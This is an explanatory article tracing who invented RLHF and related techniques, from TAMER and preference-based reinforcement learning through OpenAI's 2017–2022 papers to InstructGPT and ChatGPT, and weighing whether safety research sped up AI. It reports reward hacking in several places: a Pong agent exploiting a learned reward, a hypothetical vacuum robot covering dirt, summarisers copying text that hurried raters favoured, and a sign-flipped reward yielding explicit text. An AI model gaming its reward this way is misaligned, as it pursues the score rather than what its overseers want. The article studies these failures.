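# Who invented RLHF, chain-of-thought prompting and process supervision, and did safety research speed up AI?

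## What are the three techniques, and what does it mean to have invented one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chain-of-thought prompting and process supervision are methods for improving the behaviour or answers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Process supervision grades each step of that reasoning, whereas the usual practice is to grade only the answer. People often credit all three to AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm.

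That credit supports two opposite stories. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI presents its move from the first version of its GPT-3 language model to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both trained with RLHF, as an early step towards models better aligned with people's wishes and easier to steer. The company calls discussing safety and capabilities separately a "false dichotomy", and adds that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. In this story, safety research succeeded, making AI more useful by making it do what people want.

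*What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of AI alignment research, describes that decade as a story of things going wrong. It argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing what AI can do, and that a "pragmatic" style of alignment work helped the three leading companies push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Both accounts cover the same field and much of the same work. The release of ChatGPT split opinion in a similar way. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* likens the release to a Rorschach test, the inkblot test in which people see different things in the same shape.

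### From a pretrained model to a useful one

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, developers run text through the network, typically training it to predict what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a "base model".

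A base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it has learned only to continue text. If someone types "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with "Lima", or it may continue with four more quiz questions because the web is full of quizzes.

Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, so good ones become more common. Deciding which outputs to reward is difficult. A program can check a sum or run code to see if it works, but no program can check whether a letter of condolence has the right tone.

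After training, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its output still depends heavily on the wording of the request, or prompt, and on how much the model writes before it answers. RLHF changes the weights, while chain-of-thought prompting does not. This matters for the history because anyone with access to a suitable model can try a new prompt in an afternoon, whereas a new training method requires data, computing power and usually a team.

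### The three techniques

RLHF supplies a reward for tasks where nobody can write one down. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, the question of which poem is better has no correct answer, but most readers will have a preference. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break the method into three steps. First, people give feedback on the model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two replies. Second, another model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model, which can rate far more poems than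 any group of people could read. In practice, developers repeat these steps several times. The reward model learns what people approve of, and Casper and colleagues stress that this can differ from what is actually good. For example, people may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked how many rolls are left when a baker makes 6 trays of 12 and sells 45, a model may reply with only a number, which may or may not be the correct 27. With a chain-of-thought prompt, which might be a worked example or just a request to reason in steps, it first writes that 6 times 12 is 72 and that 72 minus 45 is 27. The model can build on these earlier results, and a reader gets some indication of how it reached its answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about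 something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One model immediately answered a sugar cube, while another reasoned first, considering a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. The second model belongs to a newer class, reasoning systems, which developers train to write such chains routinely. The prompt and the training are separate inventions, although people often use "chain of thought" for both.

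Process supervision starts from written steps like these and grades each one. Suppose a model writes that 6 times 12 is 74, and then that 74 minus 45 is 27. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the final answer is right. Under outcome supervision, which grades only the result, the model gets full marks. Under process supervision, both steps are marked as mistakes, and developers can use those marks to train the model or to choose among several attempts at the same problem. Some safety researchers use the term more strictly, to mean that results play no part in the training signal. A company that grades every step and also rewards a correct final answer is doing process supervision in the ordinary sense but not in the strict one. People using different senses can therefore reach quite different conclusions about whether developers ever took up the idea.

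### Safety, alignment and capabilities

Bengio and colleagues define an AI system's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how competently it performs them under given conditions. Alignment is its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Those intentions may be the developer's, the user's or society's, depending on the context. Safety is broader than alignment, since a safe system is one that is unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction. Safety research is work meant to make systems safe. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides this research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, monitoring helps people spot hazards such as misuse or hidden behaviour, alignment makes the model itself less hazardous, and systemic safety deals with the wider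 setting in which people build and use it.

In a finished system, the line between alignment and capabilities looks fairly clear. A chess program that loses because it cannot see three moves ahead lacks capability, while one that could win but plays to lose has an alignment problem. *Alignment and capabilities*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two can overlap. If alignment means doing what the programmer intends, and the programmer intends the program to win, then a program that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. This seems right about that loose definition of alignment, but it has less force against the definition in Bengio and colleagues, which concerns how a system uses whatever abilities it has.

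Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" work well for describing AIs but badly for classifying research. His first reason is that good research has many effects, often unforeseen. His first example is RLHF, which makes language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who thinks alignment is very hard will regard most current work as useless or harmful. Ngo also thinks that a great deal of machine learning research improves narrow applications and fits neither category.

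Ngo proposes a grid instead. One axis runs from average behaviour to the worst case, and the other runs from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of what happens inside the model. He keeps the name "alignment research" for work near the corner that combines the worst case with the study of the model's insides, and "capabilities research" for work near the opposite corner, which combines average behaviour with engineering. He puts scaling, the practice of building ever larger models, near that second corner, and RLHF right next to it. Ngo admits that the placement of each field is subjective, but his placement of RLHF is striking because the technique is so often described as a triumph of alignment.

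Hendrycks and Mazeika keep the distinction and propose to measure it. They say a researcher with a new safety method should test how much it improves both the safety goal and general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. They call a gain in general capabilities that occurs as a side effect a capabilities externality. The same method can improve both. For example, a model can become more truthful by knowing more, which is a capability, or by being more honest about what it knows, and they advise safety researchers to work on honesty. They are also wary of learning from users' preferences across general tasks, because users prefer smarter models and training a model to please them can amount to making it smarter. They think greater capability can help or harm safety, and that safety researchers should improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

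People often apply the label without using a grid or a measurement. *Safetywashing (2024)*, a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure safety, describes "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. A history that counts every technique from a safety team as a product of safety research has the same problem.

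### Credit, motive and counterfactual effect

"Invented" covers at least four achievements, and different people can hold the credit for each.

1. Stating the idea. Someone describes the method clearly enough that a later reader would recognise it.
2. Making it work. Someone builds a system, which may be a small network or a program that plays a simple game, and shows that the method improves it.
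3. Making it work on large language models. A method that succeeds on a toy problem can fail on a large model, or cost too much to be worth using.
4. Naming and spreading it. Someone gives the method the name that sticks, or writes the paper or releases the product that leads others to adopt it.

A reasonable test for the first kind is whether the early statement contains the part that makes the technique distinctive. Lambert traces the ideas behind RLHF back through a 1662 logic textbook to Aristotle, who discussed preferences, but that does not make Aristotle its inventor. The distinctive part of RLHF is training an AI on a learned model of people's judgments. For chain of thought it is having a language model write intermediate steps before its answer, and for process supervision it is judging the steps, either alongside the result or instead of it. The fourth kind is difficult because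 people tend to credit the best-known paper with everything that came before it. Casper and colleagues avoid this by placing the roots of RLHF in economics and earlier machine learning, and crediting a 2017 paper with popularising the standard method.

Dated papers and author lists can usually show who did what, but knowing that doesn't settle why they did it or what would have happened if they hadn't. Motive is harder to establish, and the best evidence is what people wrote at the time, before they knew how things would turn out. Where someone worked is weak evidence, since a member of a safety team may simply want a model to do better at maths, and an engineer on a product team may be worried about catastrophe.

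The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference it made compared with a world without it. No document can show what would have happened in that world, so the effect has to be estimated from who else was close, how hard the missing step was, and whether anyone else had a reason to take it. Suppose a researcher who fears dangerous AI publishes a training method in March, and a product team with no interest in safety would have published the same method in June. The method has a safety origin and a safety motive, but the researcher's only effect on AI progress was to bring that method forward by three months. Researchers quite often reach the same idea independently, so this case is plausible. If the method made AI safer, the researcher brought that benefit forward by only three months too.

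The estimate can also differ for each kind of credit. An idea may be so natural that ten people would have had it within a year, while the engineering that made it work on a large model took money, skill and patience that few groups had. A safety researcher probably changed little by only stating such an idea, but may have changed a good deal by doing the engineering.

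## Who invented RLHF, and for what purpose?

People usually trace RLHF to a June 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By then the central idea was almost nine years old. Academic computer scientists had already, for practical reasons, built programs that learned to predict human approval and acted on those predictions, mostly to play games or steer robots. Safety researchers made the idea work at a much larger scale, first with modern neural networks and then with language models. Several of them also saw it as a first step toward supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check without help.

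### Learning from praise and blame

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the actions of a program called the agent. The formula is easy to write for some tasks, but for others nobody knows how. A person can give the rewards instead. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Cobot, an agent in an online text world where people met and talked, as the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment. Other groups trained robotic and simulated dogs with a technique from animal training, in which the trainer marks good performance with a click.

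In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008), at the University of Texas at Austin, added an important step by having their agent build a model of the trainer. Cobot's designers had fed human reward into a standard learning algorithm, as if it came from the environment. In TAMER, a person watches the agent play and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The program compares each signal with the one it had predicted, corrects its model, and from then on picks whichever action the model rates highest. Once the model is accurate, the agent can continue without the trainer.

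They tested this on Tetris, where human-trained agents cleared about 66 lines in their third game. The best competing method in their comparison cleared 5 lines at that point, and the others cleared none. Human feedback made the agents learn faster, but the competing methods could eventually play much better. One cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games of practice.

Knox and Stone mainly wanted agents to learn faster. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they observe that a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. They wanted agents to need fewer trials, to learn where nobody had coded a reward function, and to learn from people who cannot program. In the 2008 paper they also remark that the right behaviour for an agent serving people can depend on each person's preferences. That comes close to what safety researchers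 now call alignment, but Knox and Stone list it as a practical advantage and do not connect it with any wider danger from AI.

Unlike in modern RLHF, the trainer in their system gave a score instead of comparing alternatives. The agent also looked only one step ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer had already considered the long-term consequences. For this reason, they did not regard their algorithm as reinforcement learning. But the system still learned a model of a person's judgments, and the agent's behaviour depended entirely on that model.

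### Learning from comparisons

Scores from people are awkward to learn from. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so the same move might earn praise early in training and none later. Comparisons avoid part of this problem, since a person only has to say which of two performances is better. A separate academic field, preference-based reinforcement learning, developed around this kind of feedback.

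In France, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had a robot demonstrate a behaviour, which an expert then ranked against earlier ones. The robot used the rankings to estimate how good any behaviour was, and used the estimate to build its next attempt. They tried the method on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. A follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), explains that they had swarm robotics in mind. A swarm's goal concerns the whole group, so an expert can hardly say what reward a single robot should get, or show it what to do, but can still watch two attempts and say which was better.

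Akrour and colleagues described each attempt by the share of time the robot spent in various states of its sensors and motors, then gave each state a weight, choosing weights that agreed with the expert's rankings. Their 2012 paper added a rule for choosing which attempt to show next, so as to need as few rankings as possible. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent behaviour in simulations of a car on a mountain and of cancer treatment. By 2014 they had described the process in general terms and named it *Programming by Feedback*. The computer shows an expert two solutions, the expert picks one, and the computer updates its estimate of what the expert values and searches for a better solution. RLHF uses the same loop with different algorithms.

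A group in Germany started from a different complaint, that the numbers in reward functions are often made up. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work on medical treatment that gave a patient's death a reward of −60. That number is arbitrary, yet changing it can change which treatment the program recommends. They also point to chess, where commentators have annotated huge numbers of games with symbols for blunders and excellent moves. These symbols rank some moves above others, but they don't translate into a percentage of games won. Their method learned to rank the available actions instead of learning a reward. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did learn a reward function from pairwise comparisons, and trained an agent on it without a model of how the environment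 would respond. They said they did this because writing numeric rewards takes a lot of hand-tuning by experts.

Members of the French and German groups then surveyed the field together. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, name four difficulties with reward functions:

- An agent may earn the reward without doing the task. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that gets its reward when its camera sees no dirt, and so covers the dirt up.
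- A reward often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and these two jobs can conflict.
- Some outcomes, such as a patient's death, seem to call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms.
- Where several goals compete, somebody has to fix an exchange rate between them that nobody really knows.

The vacuum cleaner is an example of reward hacking, a standard worry in AI safety. Wirth and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on this difficulty, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others. Amodei and Christiano also worked on the 2017 paper. So the two communities were reading each other's work and trying to solve much of the same problem. The academics mainly wanted reinforcement learning to work on more tasks and for more users. The safety researchers wanted that too, but they also expected badly specified goals to become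 more dangerous as AI systems grew more powerful.

### The 2017 algorithm

Christiano, who later led OpenAI's language model alignment team, recounts the project's history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He says that he first posted on the topic in 2015, and that he already believed the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and train it to produce actions that score well. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing this with artificial feedback from a program, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

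The result was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The method uses two neural networks. One is the agent's policy, which decides what to do in each situation. The other is a reward predictor, an early form of what people now call the reward model. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
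2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared.
3. The system adjusts the reward predictor to agree with the choices so far.

To turn choices into a reward, the method needs a rule that connects the two. The predictor gives a score to each moment of a clip. Let R1 be the total for the first clip and R2 the total for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

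P(1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

where exp(R) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. The rule itself comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

Suppose the agent is learning to do a backflip. The predictor scores three moments of the first clip at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to R1 = 2.0, and three moments of the second at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to R2 = 1.0. Since exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.0) is about 2.72, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 73%, which leaves 27% for the second. The person then chooses the second clip, perhaps because its robot jumped higher.

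The cross-entropy loss measures how wrong this prediction was. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual choice, here −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. If the person had chosen the first clip, the loss would have been 0.31. Training nudges the network's weights to lower the loss over all the comparisons. Here that means lowering the scores for moments like those in the first clip and raising them for moments like those in the second. If the totals moved to 1.6 and 1.4, the chance for the second clip would rise to 45% and the loss would fall to about 0.80. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give the first clip a 73% chance. When the person calls two clips equal, each counts as half preferred, and the system discards pairs the person could not compare.

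Christiano and colleagues adjusted this basic scheme in several ways. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since even careful raters make mistakes. They trained several predictors on different samples of the comparisons and averaged them. They also asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, although on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

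The reward predictor makes the method practical. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience in a game, but people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and the predictor supplied the rewards for the rest.

### Backflips, robots and Atari

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again after 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. Nobody had a reward function for the backflip, and Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how to write one. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in a racing game to keep level with other cars. They gave the feedback for these three behaviours themselves.

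For a stricter test, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent, and used it to measure success. On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, the agent did slightly better than one trained on the true reward itself. They suspect that the learned reward was more helpful because it gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success.

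Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. On Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained with human feedback beat the ordinary method it was compared with, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while an agent exploring at random rarely passed one.

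One failure is important for safety. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what it missed. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to very long rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. The agent had hacked a learned reward, so replacing the formula with human judgment had not removed the problem that Wirth and colleagues illustrate with the vacuum cleaner.

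Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as the 2012 and 2014 papers by Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. They also cite Knox and Stone for learning a reward function in much simpler settings. They say their contribution is to scale the approach up. Akrour's group had worked with small problems and hand-designed features, whereas the 2017 agents controlled simulated bodies with dozens of moving parts or learned from the Atari screen. Short clips also helped the 2017 experiments use about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's with less than ten times as much human time.

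Other researchers described the paper in similar terms. The survey by Wirth and colleagues, published that December, lists it in a table of methods that learn what the expert values, alongside ten others going back to 2010. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes it as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks.

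*Deep TAMER*, which appeared in September 2017, brought Knox and Stone's approach to deep networks. Nine people each trained an agent to play Atari bowling, and after 15 minutes every agent matched or beat its trainer's own average score. The work covered only one game and used direct praise and blame instead of comparisons, so it isn't equivalent to what OpenAI and DeepMind did. But it suggests that human feedback would have reached deep learning at about the same time without them.

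### From robots to language models

Christiano wanted to move to language models almost immediately. By his account, he planned to finish a version in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who worked on language models at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype using LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. The later successes built on the large pretrained models that OpenAI was developing in the meantime, which suggests that the method needed such models.

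Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. Christiano recalls that Irving was more convinced than he was that language was the right domain, and that Irving wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. Its first RLHF project took until 2019, partly because the team had to build the infrastructure while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

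That project was *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, and the team trained the reward model on their picks.

Language brings a difficulty that a simulated robot does not. The reward model has only seen fairly normal text, so its scores for strange text are unreliable, and an algorithm that looks for high scores will find the strange text. When the team trained a model to write positive continuations with nothing to hold it back, it produced strings of words such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

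final reward = reward model's score − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to a piece of text, p_old is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Suppose a summary scores 3.0, β is 0.1, and the new model has become 1,000 times as likely as the original to write that summary. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the penalty is about 0.69 and the final reward is about 2.31. The model can still drift from the original, but the reward favors this only where the gain in score is larger than the penalty.

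Ziegler and colleagues took this penalty from work that Natasha Jaques and colleagues published in 2017 and 2019. The 2017 work used rewards based on music theory, and the 2019 work trained dialogue systems on preferences that people reveal indirectly in conversation. Neither author list overlaps with OpenAI's, so one of the parts that make RLHF usable on language models came from outside the safety teams.

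The results were mixed. For style, 5,000 comparisons were plenty. People preferred the trained model's happy or vividly descriptive continuations to the untrained model's at least 86% of the time. For summaries, the team collected 60,000 judgments and got what they call "smart copiers". The model copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and the copying was smart mainly in that it skipped the preamble. Raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the model's summaries. The team calls the 96% figure worrisome and suspects that raters, in a hurry, judged whether a summary was accurate by checking whether it was copied.

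A coding error by the team reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would have produced gibberish, but with the penalty reversed too, the model kept writing fluent English. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

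Other people were working on much the same thing. Ziegler and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Florian Böhm and colleagues as concurrent work. Böhm's team also learned a reward function for summaries from human evaluations and used it to train a model with reinforcement learning. They used ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and people preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model trained on ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference. Ziegler and colleagues say that Böhm's team examined the learned reward in more detail, while they themselves were interested in more tasks, more data and larger models. They also cite others who had already used human judgments as rewards for translation and dialogue.

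Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used the same overall design with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The biggest changes were in how the researchers worked with the raters. Ziegler's team had sent raters' judgments to the model continuously during training, which made poor work hard to catch. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and gave them regular feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

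The result with 64,832 comparisons was much clearer. People preferred the small model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for this lowered their scores by about five percentage points. The models also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

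The paper notes a weakness in this comparison. Raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, but nobody put the same effort into writing high-quality summaries for the larger model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF beat imitation of what Reddit users happened to write, but not whether it would beat imitation of carefully written examples. This matters when estimating how much RLHF contributed to later chatbots. The method also took a lot of computing power. Reinforcement learning for the larger model used about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 specialised chips for a day.

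Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of optimizing too heavily for the reward model's score. People liked the summaries more at first. With further optimization, the scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Optimizing for ROUGE led to the same pattern, but quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

### What the researchers were trying to do

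Christiano did not think RLHF would be enough. In his 2023 account, he lists reasons to expect simple versions to fail. Judging the consequences of an AI's actions is hard, and an AI could behave well until it caused harm too quickly for anyone to correct. He was interested in fixes for these problems, above all iterated amplification, his proposal to train an AI on the judgments of a person who has help from copies of the AI. To judge a long report, for instance, the person might ask one copy to check the figures and another to check the sources, then combine their answers. Training on these judgments yields a better AI, whose copies can help with harder tasks, and the process repeats.

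Irving's favoured approach, debate, has a similar purpose. Two AIs argue for opposite answers before a human judge, in the hope that each exposes the other's mistakes. Both proposals depend on training an AI with human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. Christiano writes that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought even the simple version was impractical, and so weren't interested in its deeper problems. RLHF was a way to remove that objection and give people a reason to work on solving those problems. Christiano had hoped for a first prototype of amplification with language models by around the end of 2018, and says his timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

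In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano guesses that the possibility of failing to align AI makes humanity's future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

He wrote his account of the RLHF work after the release of ChatGPT, in answer to critics who thought the research had done harm, so it needs checking against what the researchers wrote at the time. The papers largely support his account but also give other motives. The 2017 paper begins with the benefit to reinforcement learning, which could have far more impact if it did not need a well-specified reward. It then raises concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, citing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among other works, and ends with the hope that powerful systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". Its main text does not mention amplification.

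Ziegler and colleagues say in their 2019 paper that their work matters "both from a capability and safety perspective". For capability, they argue that imitation alone cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes its own text, and that automatic measures are poor guides to quality. For safety, they name amplification and debate as methods that need AI systems and people to communicate in natural language. This is good evidence for Christiano's account, since they wrote it more than three years before the argument over ChatGPT. Stiennon and colleagues say their research is "primarily motivated" by the benefits of aligning algorithms with what their designers want. They are particularly interested in tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, and they suggest training AI systems to help with the evaluation, citing the amplification paper.

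They also saw that the method would make AI more useful. They warned that people could use it to train manipulative models, and that improving AI's ability to do human work made large job losses more likely. They did not discuss whether it might bring dangerous AI closer, which critics later said it did.

The authors may not all have had the same motive. Christiano and Irving each had a plan that RLHF was meant to serve. Radford contributed to the prototype and to both language papers, but those contributions don't show what he hoped to achieve, and the 2020 paper marks every author except him and Amodei as a member of Christiano's team. The papers' arguments about capability may also have been aimed partly at machine learning researchers, who were more likely to adopt a method that improved their results.

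### Who gets which kind of credit

Academics with no evident concern about catastrophic AI deserve the credit for stating the idea. Knox and Stone had an agent act on a learned model of human approval in 2008, and Akrour and colleagues had agents learning from an expert's rankings by 2011. Christiano's first post came four years later. He may well have reached the idea independently, but others had already published it.

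Credit for making the method work is harder to assign, because it depends on the size of the problem. The same academics had working systems for Tetris, mazes and small simulations. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were the first to show that comparisons could train deep reinforcement learning agents with a practical amount of human feedback, which was a real advance on earlier work. But *Deep TAMER* followed in September 2017, and Wirth and his co-authors were still improving methods for learning rewards from comparisons. Without the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, something similar would probably have appeared within a year or two.

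OpenAI's safety researchers have their strongest claim to RLHF in its application to large language models. They built the infrastructure, trained the largest models, and learned from a failure in 2019 that managing raters could matter as much as the algorithm. But they borrowed the drift penalty from Jaques, and Böhm's team had a smaller version of the same system that year. Unlike the others, they had access to OpenAI's pretrained models, a great deal of computing power, and a reason to persist after a prototype failed and the first full attempt produced models that mostly copied text. Christiano's plan for amplification supplied much of that reason, so this is the stage where the safety motive most plausibly changed what happened.

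The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came late. The phrase is in none of the three OpenAI titles, and the closest wording in the 2017 paper, "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback", describes earlier experiments by Knox and others. The 2017 paper popularised the method, but the method began to reach the public through the team behind the 2020 paper, which had refined it until it seemed, in Christiano's words, "production-ready". Some members then started applying it to OpenAI's products. That effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe, and the team's work led to InstructGPT.

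## How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Estimates range from a few days to several months, depending on who is guessing and whether the guess covers RLHF alone or ChatGPT as a whole. Most come from an argument in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, between Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. The two disagreed about what a chatbot built without RLHF would have been like, and more evidence on that has come out since.

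### InstructGPT

Ryan Lowe's team applied the method that had worked for summaries to nearly anything OpenAI's customers might type. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT, as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, with Lowe and Jan Leike as leads. InstructGPT was close to a product from the start, since most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier version on OpenAI's website. Nearly half of those prompts were requests to write something, such as a story.

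Training had three stages:

1. Imitation. About 40 contractors wrote the replies they would want to see, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Ranking four replies settles six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine settles 36, so this gathers data much faster than showing people one pair at a time. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
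3. Reinforcement learning. An algorithm called PPO adjusted the imitating model so that its replies scored well with the reward model, using about 31,000 more prompts.

Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, told the AI-monitoring company Arize that the reward model was the "really critical piece" of the method.

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, a loss of performance that comes with better alignment. They recovered most of it by mixing some ordinary pre-training into the reinforcement learning, which then tried to maximise

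reward model's score − β × ln(p_new / p_imitation) + γ × ln(p_new for web text)

The middle term is the same drift penalty as in the 2019 work, but here it measures drift from the imitating model. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary web text well. β and γ set how much these two terms count.

Contractors preferred replies from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to replies from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

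All this took little compute. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing a million billion operations a second gets through in a day. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60, or 1.6% as much, and the imitation stage alone took 4.9, or 0.13%. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, at least for their customers' tasks, money spent on aligning existing models went further than money spent on training larger ones. They meant this to encourage alignment research, but it also gave companies a commercial reason to invest in it.

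Much of the gain was in ease of use. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 could do many such tasks, but it needed more careful prompting. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions, and when asked for toxic text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. So RLHF probably sped up AI mainly by making models more useful, which attracts customers and investment, and much less by giving them new abilities.

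### ChatGPT

The method reached the wider public through John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the 2017 paper on PPO. He led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to an interview with him by Manke at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2024 Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had moved his team to language models after GPT-3 came out in 2020. One of its projects, WebGPT, answered questions by searching the web. People who ask questions usually want to ask follow-ups, he said, so the team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. They built it on GPT-3.5, a newer base model that OpenAI had finished training in early 2022.

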